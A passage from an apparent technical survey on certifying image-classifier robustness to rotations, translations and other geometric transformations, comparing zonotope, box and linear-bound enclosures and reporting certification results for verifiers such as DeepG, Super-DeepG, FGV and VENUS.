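The set is stored as a list of generators and a table of exponents. For a translation within one unit square, the generators are g₁, g₂ and D/4, and the exponents of (a, b) are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). This takes hardly more memory than the zonotope but describes the curved surface exactly. The description remains exact under contrast and brightness changes before clipping, because the contrast factor only multiplies the terms by another variable. The formula changes at whole-pixel shifts, so translations of up to 2 pixels in each direction still need 16 sets.

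Affine layers transform polynomial zonotopes without error, as they do ordinary ones, but ReLU must be approximated. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) replaces ReLU with a quadratic function and adds a bound on the error. For a neuron that ranges over [−1, 1], the quadratic is (x + 1)²/4, which exceeds ReLU by between 0 and 0.25. The slanted band of an ordinary zonotope is 0.5 high on the same range, twice as much. The advantage shrinks when the neuron's range extends much further on one side of zero than on the other.

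Each quadratic step also doubles the highest power of a and b. After L layers, there can be (2^L + 1)² different products of their powers, or 1,089 after five layers, not counting the terms for approximation errors. Kochdumper and colleagues therefore recommend simplifying the set after each layer in deep networks.

They also allow the ordinary slanted band in place of the quadratic function, which is a useful compromise for translations. The band is linear, so it creates no new products, and every neuron's value keeps the form of a constant plus βa + γb + δab plus error terms. Evaluating the shared part at the four corners, where a and b are ±1, gives its exact range. The verifier avoids the input error with almost no extra computation, and only the layers still introduce approximations.

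Other work has used exact products for different purposes. *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features* (2024) uses them because its networks multiply uncertain quantities together. Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) model analog chips in which two manufacturing parameters affect every weight through polynomials, much as two shift distances affect every pixel. Their method took less than two seconds per input on an MNIST network, compared with about eight hours to simulate the circuit. The networks were small, but the result suggests that carrying two shared parameters through every layer is practical.

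### How far AI2's claim holds

As Gehr and colleagues stated, a set of zonotopes can precisely cover the region of translated images. With bilinear interpolation, enclosing shifts along one axis exactly takes at most one zonotope per pixel of movement, plus one if the range does not begin at a whole pixel. The enclosure is not exact for shifts along both axes, but a hundred zonotopes per unit square bring the extra generator below one grey level for an isolated white pixel, and below about 1.3 grey levels for any image.

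The interpolation rule matters as well as the small number of parameters. Rounding to whole pixels gives a finite list of images. Bicubic interpolation, which uses 16 neighbouring pixels and weights that are cubic in s and t, generally turns even a shift along one axis into a curve. Splitting then reduces the error but does not remove it, though a polynomial zonotope with powers up to 3 is still exact.

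The amount of splitting also depends on the image. For an image made only of vertical stripes that continue beyond the frame, D is zero and one zonotope captures each unit square exactly. A checkerboard of single pixels gives the largest possible entries of D and requires twice as many zonotopes as an isolated white pixel for the same error at each pixel.

The range of shifts has the greatest effect on the total, because the number of unit squares grows with the range's area in pixels. On MNIST, shifts of up to 5 per cent of the image's width in either direction along both axes are at most 1.4 pixels per axis and touch 16 unit squares. On a 224 × 224 pixel photograph, the same percentage allows shifts of up to 11.2 pixels per axis, which touch 576 squares before any further splitting to reduce the product term.

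## Rotations

A rotation has only one parameter, the angle, but it moves each pixel by a different distance or in a different direction. Each pixel therefore has its own interpolation weights, which change with the angle, so the four-image formula for translations does not apply.

### From the angle to a pixel value

Measure positions in pixels from the centre of the image, with u to the right and v upwards. To find the brightness at (u, v) after a rotation by θ, a program turns this position back by θ and looks up the original image there. In the formula that Cohen and colleagues use, the lookup point is

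u′ = u cos θ + v sin θ, v′ = −u sin θ + v cos θ.

This point usually falls between pixel centres, so the program interpolates. Inside one cell (the square between four neighbouring pixel centres), bilinear interpolation gives a brightness of the form

k₀ + k₁u′ + k₂v′ + k₃u′v′,

where the four pixel values determine the constants. The product u′v′ equals uv cos 2θ + ½(v² − u²) sin 2θ. Within a cell, the pixel value is therefore a constant plus a wave that repeats every 360 degrees and another that repeats every 180 degrees.

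The curve bends for two reasons. First, the lookup point moves along an arc. This matters less the further the pixel is from the centre, because a large circle is nearly straight over the width of a cell. Second, the product term bends the curve wherever the image has fine detail in both directions, at any distance from the centre.

When the lookup point crosses into the next cell, a new set of four constants applies. The brightness stays continuous, but its slope usually changes abruptly, which leaves a kink in the curve. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, name these kinks as one reason rotations are hard to enclose.

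Balunović and colleagues follow one pixel of an MNIST digit, 2.5 pixels to the right of the centre and 0.5 above it, as the digit turns clockwise by 45 degrees. Its lookup point moves from (2.5, 0.5) to about (1.4, 2.1), entering a new cell at 24.7 degrees and another at 42.7 degrees. The pixel's value changes little at first, from 0.98 at 6 degrees to 0.92 at 23 degrees. After the first crossing it drops quickly, to 0.44 at 40 degrees and 0.30 at 45 degrees, so no single straight line follows the curve closely.

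### The arc of a linear ramp

The simplest image to rotate is a ramp whose brightness rises linearly from left to right. Write it as M + X, where M is a uniform grey image and X is positive on the right and negative on the left, in proportion to the distance from the centre. Let Y be the same ramp turned upright. If the ramp continues beyond the frame, so that no black corners appear, the image rotated by θ is

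M + (cos θ)X + (sin θ)Y.

Bilinear interpolation reproduces a linear ramp exactly, so it introduces no kinks. In a square image, X and Y are perpendicular and equally long, so the rotated images lie on a circle in a plane, however many pixels they have.

Rotations between −h and h trace an arc of this circle. Along the arc, sin θ ranges from −sin h to sin h and cos θ from cos h to 1. The arc therefore fits in a rectangle, which is a zonotope with centre M + ½(1 + cos h)X and generators (sin h)Y and ½(1 − cos h)X.

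The half-sides are 0.259 and 0.017 for h = 15 degrees, and 0.052 and 0.0007 for h = 3 degrees. If the ramp runs from black at one edge to white at the other, the short generator changes each pixel by at most about 2 grey levels at 15 degrees and about a tenth of a level at 3 degrees.

The spurious images in the rectangle are ramps with the wrong contrast. The midpoint between the two ends of a 15-degree arc is the original ramp with 3.4 per cent less contrast, and every convex enclosure must contain it. Two corners of the rectangle also lie outside the circle, where the contrast is 3.3 per cent too high. For small angles, the convex hull of the arc fills about two-thirds of the rectangle.

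A box is much looser. Rotating the ramp brightens the top half of the image and darkens the bottom half, or the reverse, so the average brightness stays the same. The smallest box that encloses these rotations also contains images in which both halves are brighter. For a 28 × 28 ramp and h = 15 degrees, the average brightness in the box can rise by about 17 grey levels.

Even in this simplest case, no finite set of zonotopes is exact, because an arc has no straight segments, unlike the path of a shift along one axis.

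### Finer detail turns faster

Most images contain finer detail than a ramp. A pinwheel pattern with m identical blades looks the same after a turn of 360/m degrees, so a rotation by θ takes it through mθ degrees of its cycle. Any image is a sum of such patterns, one for each m, plus a pattern of concentric rings that rotation leaves unchanged.

Zhao, Shkolnisky and Singer (2014), in *Fast Steerable Principal Component Analysis*, use this decomposition for electron microscope images of molecules, which can appear at any angle. A rotation by α multiplies the component that repeats m times around the centre by e^(−imα), which turns it by m times the angle. The component therefore moves along a circular arc like the ramp's (the case m = 1), but with half-angle mh instead of h. When mh is at most 90 degrees, the half-sides of the rectangle are sin mh and (1 − cos mh)/2. The table gives them for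 rotations of up to 3 degrees either way.

| Repetitions (m) | Half-angle of the arc | Half-side along the arc | Half-side across the arc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3° | 0.052 | 0.0007 |
| 5 | 15° | 0.259 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 30° | 0.500 | 0.067 |
| 20 | 60° | 0.866 | 0.250 |
| 30 | 90° | 1.000 | 0.500 |

For m = 30, a rotation too small to matter to most people already moves the component through a semicircle, and the rectangle around that semicircle is half as wide as it is long.

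The size of the image limits m, because a blade thinner than a pixel would disappear. Zhao and colleagues' bounds put the highest m between 2R − 3.5 and πR − 2.0 for a disc of radius R pixels that contains the finest detail the grid can hold. The highest m is therefore between 25 and 41 for a disc 28 pixels across, and between 221 and 349 for a disc 224 pixels across. Their analysis assumes ideal rotation and a smooth image underneath the pixels. Bilinear interpolation adds kinks and some blur, so these circles describe interpolated images only approximately.

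All the components turn together, and an enclosure should preserve this relation. If a verifier gives each component its own rectangle, the enclosure also contains images in which the coarse shape has turned 3 degrees one way and the fine detail 3 degrees the other way. Sanyal, Sottile and Sturmfels (2009), in *Orbitopes*, describe the difference for full turns. The convex hull of the images is the product of two discs if two components turn independently, but a smaller four-dimensional body if they share one angle. Carathéodory first studied this smaller body a century earlier.

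### A full turn contains the blurred average

A convex enclosure of all 360 degrees of rotation must contain the average of all the rotated images. Over a full turn, every component with m ≥ 1 averages to zero, leaving only the rings. Zhao and colleagues derive this for a whole collection of images and their mirror images, and find that the average is radially symmetric. Each pixel of the average has the mean brightness of the circle it lies on, so a digit becomes a set of blurred rings.

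A convex enclosure of all rotations of an image also contains their average, so some pairs of images cannot both be certified as belonging to different classes, whatever the classifier. Suppose one image shows two white dots on opposite sides of the centre, and another shows two dots at the same distance from the centre but 90 degrees apart. No rotation turns one into the other, so a classifier could distinguish them at every angle. But averaging either image over a full turn gives the same faint ring. The classifier can give this ring only one label, so if the two images need different labels, a proof that uses one convex enclosure for the full turn must fail for at least one of them.

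The average is also the centre of the convex hull. Rotation preserves the length of each component, so the rotated images all lie on a sphere centred on the average. Sanyal and colleagues use this to prove that every rotated image is an exposed point, meaning that some linear score is highest at that image alone. No rotated image is therefore a weighted average of the others. Unless the image consists only of rings, the hull has infinitely many exposed points. A zonotope has finitely many corners, so it cannot equal even the hull.

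Smaller ranges of angles produce less blur. Averaging over rotations from −h to h multiplies the component with m repetitions by sin(mh)/(mh), with the angle in radians. A component with 12 repetitions disappears from the average over rotations of up to 15 degrees either way, but 94 per cent of it remains when the limit is 3 degrees. Splitting the range therefore removes most of the blur from the enclosures, so the classifier no longer has to recognise an image without its fine detail.

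### Turning linear bounds into a zonotope

A verifier rarely works with pinwheels. It bounds each pixel separately by functions that are linear in the angle. If the lower and upper bounds on a pixel are parallel, converting them to a zonotope takes one line of algebra. Suppose that for angles within h of θ₀, pixel i satisfies

aᵢθ + bᵢ ≤ pᵢ(θ) ≤ aᵢθ + bᵢ + dᵢ.

Write θ = θ₀ + he₀, where e₀ ranges over [−1, 1]. Every value between the two bounds then has the form

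(aᵢθ₀ + bᵢ + dᵢ/2) + haᵢe₀ + (dᵢ/2)eᵢ,

where eᵢ also ranges over [−1, 1]. The variable e₀ is the same for all pixels, so the numbers haᵢ form one shared generator, which moves the whole image as the angle changes. Each eᵢ belongs to one pixel and gives it a small generator of length dᵢ/2. An MNIST digit therefore needs up to 785 generators. The band between two parallel lines is the same shape that Singh and colleagues use for ReLU in DeepZ, with the angle in place of the neuron's input.

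The pixel that Balunović and colleagues follow shows how large the two parts can be. They sample a few angles, fit a line below the sampled values and then lower it until it is certain to stay below the values between the samples too. This moves the lower bound from 1.07 − 0.9φ to 0.97 − 0.9φ, with the angle φ in radians. At φ = 0.4 the final line is at 0.61 but the pixel's value is 0.92, so a parallel upper bound must be at least 0.31 above this line. Over the range of 45 degrees, the pixel's entry in the shared generator has magnitude 0.35, and its own generator is at least 0.155 long, or 40 grey levels. A single zonotope is too coarse for this range.

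Their method chooses the lower and upper bounds independently, so the slopes usually differ and the resulting set is generally not a zonotope. Suppose one pixel equals t exactly as t goes from 0 to 1, while another lies between 0 and t. Together they fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), which is not a zonotope because it has no centre of symmetry. Verifiers that accept any pair of linear bounds, such as DeepPoly, can still use such bounds. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) used DeepPoly to give the first proof of robustness to rotations with interpolation.

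The gap between unequal bounds changes with the angle, so the length of eᵢ's generator depends on e₀. This creates a product e₀eᵢ, which a zonotope cannot represent. The sets in *Quadratic Zonotopes* (2014) allow products of two variables and can represent these bounds exactly. They can also follow smooth bends, although a quadratic curve cannot reproduce a kink. For the ramp with h = 15 degrees, a term in e₀² reduces the gap across the arc from 0.034 to about 0.0006.

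To stay with ordinary zonotopes, a verifier can give both bounds the average of their slopes and set the gap between them to its previous maximum. This at most doubles the average gap, because the maximum of a gap that changes linearly and is never negative is at most twice its average. Choosing parallel bounds for the curve from the start can give a smaller gap.

As with translations, bounding each pixel separately discards relations between pixels. In the ramp, the curvature error is the same small change of contrast everywhere. The rectangle represents this change with one generator, but separate bounds let the error vary independently at each pixel.

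### What halving the range achieves

Splitting the range of angles into shorter pieces reduces the error of parallel sloping bounds faster than that of a box wherever the curve of a pixel's value is smooth. A box must cover the whole change in the value over a piece, which is proportional to the piece's length L. Sloping bounds need to cover only the curve's deviation from a straight line. If the second derivative is at most c in magnitude, the curve stays within cL²/8 of the line between its endpoints. At a kink, where the slope jumps, the deviation is again proportional to L.

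| What the bounds must cover | Gap for a piece of length L | Effect of halving L |
|---|---|---|
| Box, where the value changes at a constant rate s | sL | halves |
| Sloping bounds, constant second derivative c | cL²/8 | falls to a quarter |
| Sloping bounds, kink in the middle where the slope jumps by j | jL/4 | halves |

The ramp shows the difference between the first two rows. When h falls to a fifth, from 15 to 3 degrees, the long side of the rectangle also falls to a fifth (from 0.259 to 0.052), but the short side falls to a twenty-fifth.

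This quadratic improvement was the original attraction of affine arithmetic, the method of calculating with zonotopes that Comba and Stolfi introduced in 1993. They describe its errors as approximately quadratic in the input uncertainty, and *Affine Arithmetic* contrasts this with the linear errors of interval calculations. The advantage requires smooth functions, but interpolated images are smooth only inside the cells.

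At a sharp peak, sloping bounds may be no better than a box. One example is a single white pixel at the middle of the right edge of a 28 × 28 image. As the image rotates, the pixel's lookup point moves almost vertically, by 0.24 pixels per degree. Over a 4-degree piece centred on the peak, its brightness falls equally fast on both sides, from 1 to about 0.53 at each end. The best parallel bounds are horizontal lines, which leave a gap of 0.47, the same as the width of the box. The gap shrinks to 0.24 with 2-degree pieces and 0.12 with 1-degree pieces.

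Cutting the range exactly at a kink removes the error there, as it does for translations. But pixels cross into new cells at different angles in a rotation, whereas in a translation they all cross at the same shifts. A lookup point at distance r from the centre crosses about 8r grid lines in a full turn. In a 28 × 28 image, all the pixels together make roughly 190 crossings per degree, although a crossing inside a uniformly black area causes no kink. Cutting a range of 60 degrees at every kink would produce thousands of pieces, and those pieces would still be curved.

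The slow improvement at kinks matters less for scores that depend on many pixels. Once the pieces are short enough that most pixels have at most one kink in each, halving a piece halves the average number of pixels with a kink in it. Half as many pixels then have errors half as large, so the kinks' total contribution falls to a quarter, although the largest error in any single pixel still only halves.

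Batten and colleagues reduce the gap without splitting, by bounding each pixel with several lines from below and several from above. Two upper lines, for example, can fit a single sharp peak closely. With two lines on each side, the advantage over single lines grew with the rotation angle up to 15 degrees, the largest they report. As lines are added, the bounds approach the convex hull of the pixel's curve, but they can never follow a dip between two peaks. The result is a convex polyhedron instead of a zonotope, so the verifier must handle extra linear constraints, but it runs once instead of once per piece.

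### Image size and the number of pieces

The centre of a corner pixel in a 28 × 28 image is 13.5√2, or 19.1, pixels from the centre of the image, so it moves 0.33 pixels per degree of rotation (19.1 × π/180). In a 224 × 224 image, the distance is 157.7 pixels and the movement is 2.75 pixels per degree.

| | 28 × 28 | 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of a corner pixel per degree | 0.33 pixels | 2.75 pixels |
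| Rotation that moves it by one pixel | 3.0° | 0.36° |
| Pieces for ±30°, at most a quarter of a pixel each | 80 | 661 |

*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) describes the same difficulty for a single original pixel. With its interpolation rule, an original pixel affects the rotated pixel only while the lookup point is less than one pixel away. The original pixel's weight is zero at most angles, then rises to as much as 1 and falls back to zero within a range of at most 6 degrees at the corner of an MNIST image, and at most 0.73 degrees at the corner of the larger image. A piece much longer than that contains the whole rise and fall, so linear bounds have to allow almost any value at every angle. The paper concludes that verification without splitting is infeasible.

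Even when pixels move at most a quarter of a pixel per piece, the worst-case error is visible. A single white pixel in the corner would still need its own generator of about 0.08, or 22 grey levels. This error comes from a kink, so it shrinks only in proportion to the length of the pieces. Reducing it below one grey level would take about 1,800 pieces for the small image and 14,900 for the large one. Pixels closer to the centre have smaller errors because they move less, and the corners of an MNIST digit are usually black.

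Gehr and colleagues are therefore right that a set of zonotopes can cover a range of rotations as precisely as desired, but the number needed depends on the resolution. For a fixed range of angles and a fixed movement per zonotope, this number grows in proportion to the image's width, whereas for translations by a fixed percentage it grows with the square of the width. A 224 × 224 image is eight times as wide as an MNIST digit and has 64 times as many pixels, so it needs about eight times as many zonotopes, each with up to 64 times as many small generators.

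More pixels make a rotation harder to enclose only if they add detail. Enlarging a digit eightfold with smooth interpolation makes each point move eight times as many pixels per degree, but the brightness changes only about an eighth as much from one pixel to the next. The enlarged digit's components still repeat the same number of times around the centre, so their arcs do not get longer. A photograph with fine texture out to its corners does need the shorter pieces.

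The number of pieces also depends on how much error the classifier can tolerate. In one comparison, Cohen and colleagues used linear bounds on pieces of 2 degrees for an MNIST network and 0.0125 degrees for a CIFAR-10 network. The CIFAR-10 pieces were 160 times shorter, although a corner pixel in the 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 images moves only about 15 per cent further per degree than in MNIST.

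## What certification experiments show for rotated and translated images

Singh and colleagues gave the first proof of robustness to interpolated rotations, using the verifier DeepPoly. They enclosed the rotated images in boxes, which they computed with interval arithmetic, going from a range of angles to a range of lookup points, then a range of interpolation weights, and finally a range of brightness for each pixel. Interval arithmetic can let the weights add up to more than 1, so they also bounded each pixel by the smallest and largest values being averaged, and kept only the brightness values that both bounds allow.

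The experiment used one MNIST image, a handwritten 3, and a network with 610 hidden units. Every pixel could first change by up to 0.001, and the image could then rotate by any angle from −45 to 65 degrees. Each box covered a range of angles and was computed by dividing that range into small steps, bounding the pixels for each step, and taking the smallest box around all the results. Using more steps makes a box tighter without adding runs of the network analysis.

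| Boxes | Angles per box | Steps per box | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110° | 1 | failed |
| 1 | 110° | 10,000 | failed |
| 220 | 0.5° | 1 | failed |
| 220 | 0.5° | 300 | succeeded |

With 10,000 steps, the single box is close to the smallest possible one, but it failed because even the smallest box around 110 degrees of rotation contains too many spurious inputs. The 220 boxes with one step each failed because interval arithmetic made some of them wider than necessary. The successful proof took eight minutes for this one digit.

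### Linear bounds from sampled angles

Balunović and colleagues kept DeepPoly as the verifier but gave it linear bounds on each pixel instead of intervals. Their program, DeepG, treats the whole calculation as a function of the angle and works from samples of that function, rather than following errors through the sines, cosines and interpolation weights one operation at a time. Their example is the pixel from the previous section, as the image rotates clockwise by up to 45 degrees.

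The first step fits a line to five samples of the pixel's value. At angles φ of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. A linear program finds the line that never exceeds these values and has the smallest average distance from them. The result is 1.07 − 0.9φ, which touches the first and last samples.

This line is a valid lower bound at the samples but not everywhere. At φ = 0 it equals 1.07, which is brighter than white, and at 45 degrees it equals 0.36, although the pixel's value is 0.30. The second step finds a guaranteed limit on the violation, which is how far the line rises above the curve. Trying more angles could not guarantee a limit, so DeepG also computes how fast the violation can change. If the violation's slope is at most L in magnitude over a range of length ℓ, the violation in that range exceeds its midpoint value by at most Lℓ/2.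 DeepG repeatedly divides the range with the highest limit until it has determined the largest violation to within a chosen tolerance. Here the tolerance is 0.02 and the resulting limit is 0.08.

The third step lowers the line by the sum of these two numbers, giving the final bound, 0.97 − 0.9φ. DeepG computes the upper bound the same way. Balunović and colleagues proved that the bounds approach the pair of lines with the smallest average gap as the number of samples grows and the tolerance shrinks.

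They also measured how precise the bounds need to be, in a test that combined rotations of up to 2 degrees with scaling (enlarging or shrinking the image) by up to 5 per cent. With 100 samples and a tolerance of 0.1, the average gap between the two bounds was 0.032, or 8 grey levels, and the certified rate was 54.8 per cent. Reducing the tolerance to 0.01 cut the gap to 2.6 grey levels and raised the rate to 96.5 per cent. Using 10,000 samples and a far smaller tolerance halved the gap, but raised the rate by only 1.7 percentage points and took almost 40 times as long.

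### Boxes and linear bounds on equal pieces

Balunović and colleagues compared DeepG with the interval method on the same pieces of the parameter range, with about the same computing time for each. They used 100 images from each test set and left out those that the network misclassified before any transformation. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. Shearing slants an image by moving each row sideways in proportion to its distance above or below the centre. The "failures found" column gives the percentage of images for which at least one of 100 random transformations changed the label.

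| Test set | Largest change in either direction | Failures found | Certified with boxes | Certified with linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation 30° | 0% | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST | Translation 2 pixels, both axes | 1.0% | 0% | 77.0% |
| MNIST | Scaling 5%, rotation 5°, contrast 5%, brightness 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 34.0% |
| MNIST | Shearing 2%, rotation 2°, scaling 2%, contrast 2%, brightness 0.001 | 0% | 1.0% | 72.0% |
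| Fashion-MNIST | Scaling 20% | 11.2% | 19.1% | 70.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Rotation 10°, contrast 2%, brightness 0.01 | 3.6% | 0% | 71.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Scaling 3%, rotation 3°, shearing 2% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 56.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation 10° | 10.8% | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation 2°, shearing 2% | 5.6% | 0% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaling 1%, rotation 1°, contrast 1%, brightness 0.001 | 3.8% | 0% | 54.4% |

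Within each row, the network, the pieces and the verifier are the same, so the difference between the last two columns comes from the enclosures. In the CIFAR-10 rotation experiment, the network classified 74 of the original images correctly. DeepG, which uses linear bounds, certified 65 of them, while boxes certified 21. Random search found failures for 8 of the images DeepG did not certify, which leaves one undecided.

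Many more images remain undecided when several changes act together. For the MNIST combination with the 34 per cent certification rate, random search found no failures, so about two-thirds of the images are neither certified nor shown to fail. This test divides its pieces among four parameters, so each piece probably covers a wider range of each parameter than it would for a rotation alone.

Most of DeepG's advantage comes from bounding the transformation as a whole. Balunović and colleagues also built a version that computes linear bounds for each addition and multiplication in turn, so every operation adds its own error. For translations of up to 0.25 pixels, boxes certified no images, the step-by-step bounds certified 14 per cent and DeepG certified 90 per cent. For scaling by up to 4 per cent, the rates were 0, 23 and 75 per cent, and for shearing by up to 10 per cent they were 0, 12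 and 38 per cent.

DeepG's bounds can also help prove that a network misclassifies every image in a region. Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020) used them to find such regions in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*. On a CIFAR-10 network, they found a region of geometric changes containing about 10^599 misclassified images in about 20 minutes.

### The same enclosures on differently trained networks

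A certified rate depends on the network as much as on the enclosure. Balunović and colleagues trained the same MNIST architecture in several ways and tried to certify each resulting network for translations of up to 2 pixels along both axes. The training methods included data augmentation, which adds randomly translated images to the training set, and PGD training, which uses images altered by a multi-step attack on their pixel values.

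| Training | Failures found | Certified with boxes | Certified with linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.0% | 0% | 12.0% |
| Augmentation | 4.0% | 0% | 46.5% |
| PGD | 45.5% | 0% | 20.2% |
| PGD and augmentation | 1.0% | 0% | 77.0% |
| DiffAI and augmentation | 6.0% | 42.0% | 66.0% |

Augmentation makes the network recognise translated images, and PGD makes it less sensitive to the small independent pixel errors that an enclosure adds. PGD alone helps little because the network still misclassifies many real translations. DiffAI, which trains a network on the verifier's bounds, is the only method in the table that makes boxes useful for certification.

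Larger CIFAR-10 networks show the same effect for rotations of up to 2 degrees. On ResNet-Tiny, which has 312,000 neurons and PGD training, linear bounds certified 91.1 per cent of the correctly classified images and boxes certified 1.3 per cent. On ResNet-18, which has 558,000 neurons and DiffAI training, linear bounds certified 82.2 per cent and boxes 77.8 per cent. However, ResNet-18 correctly classified only 40.2 per cent of ordinary images, compared with 83.8 per cent for ResNet-Tiny. Computing the linear bounds took an average of 25 seconds, whereas analysing the layers took 528 seconds per image for ResNet-Tiny and 1,652 for ResNet-18.

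Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, trained networks specifically for boxes around transformed images. Training needs new boxes for every batch, so they must be computed very quickly. The interpolation weights depend on the transformation and the image size but not on the pixel values, so the verifier, FGV, computes the range of each weight once on a graphics processor, discards the zeros (typically more than 99 per cent of the weights) and applies the rest to any number of images. Interval arithmetic then carries the boxes through the network.

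During training, they choose a random transformation for each batch and put a box around the images produced by a small range of parameters centred on it. They then penalise the network for the worst output that interval arithmetic allows for that box. The table compares the results with DeepG's on networks trained with PGD and augmentation. The percentages are of all test images, including those the network misclassifies. DeepG's 86 per cent for MNIST rotations is therefore the same result as the 87.8 per cent above, which is 86 of the 98 images that the network classified correctly.

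| Test set | Largest change in either direction | PGD training, DeepG | Training for boxes, FGV |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation 30° | 86.0% | 94.2% |
| MNIST | Translation 2 pixels, both axes | 77.0% | 89.8% |
| MNIST | Scaling 5%, rotation 5°, contrast 5%, brightness 0.01 | 34.0% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation 10° | 65.0% | 63.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation 2°, shearing 2% | 39.0% | 51.0% |

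FGV took 0.00045 seconds per rotated MNIST image, and DeepG took about 19 seconds. Yang and colleagues conclude that training a network for certification and checking it with a fast, less precise verifier works better than using tighter enclosures on networks without such training. Their comparison changes both the network and the verifier, so it cannot separate their effects.

In these experiments, the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of parameters. The MNIST rotations need 240 boxes of 0.25 degrees each. Translations of up to 2 pixels each way need 80 pieces per axis, or 6,400 boxes. The MNIST combination of five changes from the earlier table needs 16 pieces for shearing, 64 for rotation and 16 for scaling, or 16,384 boxes in total, even though contrast and brightness are not split.

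Yang and colleagues also trained a network to steer a car from camera images, and bounded its steering angle for rotations of up to 2 degrees. The certified range was 180 degrees wide after ordinary training, too wide to show where the car would go, but averaged 5.4 degrees after training for boxes. The same method produced the boxes in both cases.

### Two lines on each side

Batten and colleagues tested their tighter enclosure, which uses two lines on each side of a pixel's curve, on 50 MNIST images without splitting the parameter range. Their verifier, VENUS, uses mixed-integer programming, which can represent ReLU exactly, and stops after 30 minutes if it has no result. The table shows the results for a convolutional network.

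| Change (setting) | Certified with single lines | Certified with two lines on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation (10°) | 20% | 48% |
| Shearing (0.2) | 18% | 50% |
| Scaling (1.3) | 0% | 10% |
| Translation (0.15) | 0% | 32% |

The results for a two-layer network are less dramatic but isolate the effect of the enclosure more clearly. VENUS either certified each image or found a counterexample, so the layers contributed no approximation error. With single lines, it certified 20 per cent of the images for shearing, compared with 26 per cent with the tighter enclosure. For at least three of the 50 images, the counterexample found with single lines was therefore spurious, meaning that shearing could not have produced it. The same was true of at least one image for rotations of up to 5 degrees. Some of the remaining counterexamples may also be spurious, because even the tighter enclosure contains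 images outside the region.

Batten and colleagues also repeated two of DeepG's experiments with splitting. For MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees, DeepG certified 86 of 98 images, while VENUS certified 89 with single lines and 91 with two lines on each side. For CIFAR-10 images that were both rotated and sheared, DeepG certified 54.2 per cent, while VENUS certified 65.0 per cent with single lines and 66.0 per cent with the extra lines. In both experiments, most of the improvement came from the VENUS verifier, which also used the limits on valid brightness, rather than from the tighter bounds on the transformation.

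Papers disagree about how the MNIST experiment divides the rotation range of −30 to 30 degrees. Batten and colleagues describe ten pieces of 3 degrees each, which would cover only half the range, while Cohen and colleagues use ten pieces of 6 degrees, which cover all of it. The 6-degree pieces are probably right, because DeepG again certified 86 images when run with them.

### How many pieces each enclosure needs

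Cohen and colleagues rewrote DeepG for graphics processors as Super-DeepG, replacing the linear program with a formula. The best lower line must touch at least one sample, since otherwise it could be raised and still stay below them all. Super-DeepG therefore computes the best permitted slope through each sample and keeps the line with the smallest average distance from the samples. To correct this line, it checks a regular grid of angles all at once instead of repeatedly dividing the worst range. With 1-degree pieces, the time per MNIST image fell from 211 seconds to 0.4 seconds.

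This speed makes finer splitting practical. With ten pieces of 6 degrees, Super-DeepG certified 86 of 100 MNIST images for rotations of up to 30 degrees. With 60 pieces of 1 degree, it certified all 98 images that the network classifies correctly, so imprecision alone caused the 12 additional failures with 6-degree pieces. Using more than ten samples per piece did not significantly improve the results, and a finer grid for the correction helped only slightly.

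Cohen and colleagues divided the range of translations of up to 1 pixel along both axes into 100 squares. Over this range, DeepG and Super-DeepG both certified 98 of the 99 MNIST images that the network classified correctly, so the product term did little harm at this size.

To compare boxes with linear bounds, Cohen and colleagues took networks that Yang and colleagues had trained for FGV and looked for piece sizes at which Super-DeepG reached about the same certified rate. TinyImageNet contains 64 × 64 colour photographs in 200 classes. The numbers of pieces in the table are calculated from the reported piece sizes.

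| Test set | Largest change in either direction | Boxes (FGV) | Linear bounds (Super-DeepG) | Certified rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation 30° | 240 | 30 | 94.2% and 94.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation 10° | 100,000 | 1,600 | 63.2% and 63.1% |
| TinyImageNet | Rotation 5° | 10,000 | 125 | 13.1% and 13.0% |
| TinyImageNet | Scaling 2% | 2,000 | 40 | 15.2% and 15.9% |
| TinyImageNet | Shearing 2% | 2,000 | 40 | 18.7% and 19.4% |

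Linear bounds need 8 to 80 times fewer pieces than boxes, but boxes take so much less computation that this doesn't always save time. FGV was 85 times faster on MNIST, slightly slower on CIFAR-10 and about 1.6 to 3 times faster on TinyImageNet.

The gap is much wider on networks without geometric certified training. The next table gives FGV's highest certified rate and the smallest tested number of pieces that reached it. The last column gives the percentage of unperturbed images that the network classifies correctly, which is the most any verifier could certify.

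| Test set | Largest change in either direction | Boxes (FGV) | Linear bounds (Super-DeepG) | Correct without change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation 30° | 70% with 24,000 | 98% with 60 | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation 10° | 23% with 1,000,000 | 65% with 20 | 74% |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaling 1% | 24% with 40,000 | 75% with 2 | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | Shearing 2% | 23% with 160,000 | 69% with 2 | 72% |
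| TinyImageNet | Rotation 5° | 10% with 50,000 | 18% with 500 | 59% |
| TinyImageNet | Scaling 2% | 35% with about 57,000 | 36% with 200 | 59% |
| TinyImageNet | Shearing 2% | 47% with 40,000 | 48% with 134 | 59% |

Whether an enclosure is precise enough for certification depends on the network. For MNIST rotations, 240 boxes certified 94.2 per cent of images on the network trained for boxes, but 240 boxes of the same size certified none on the PGD network. These boxes let a pixel vary by 0.010 (2.6 grey levels) on average and by up to 32 grey levels.

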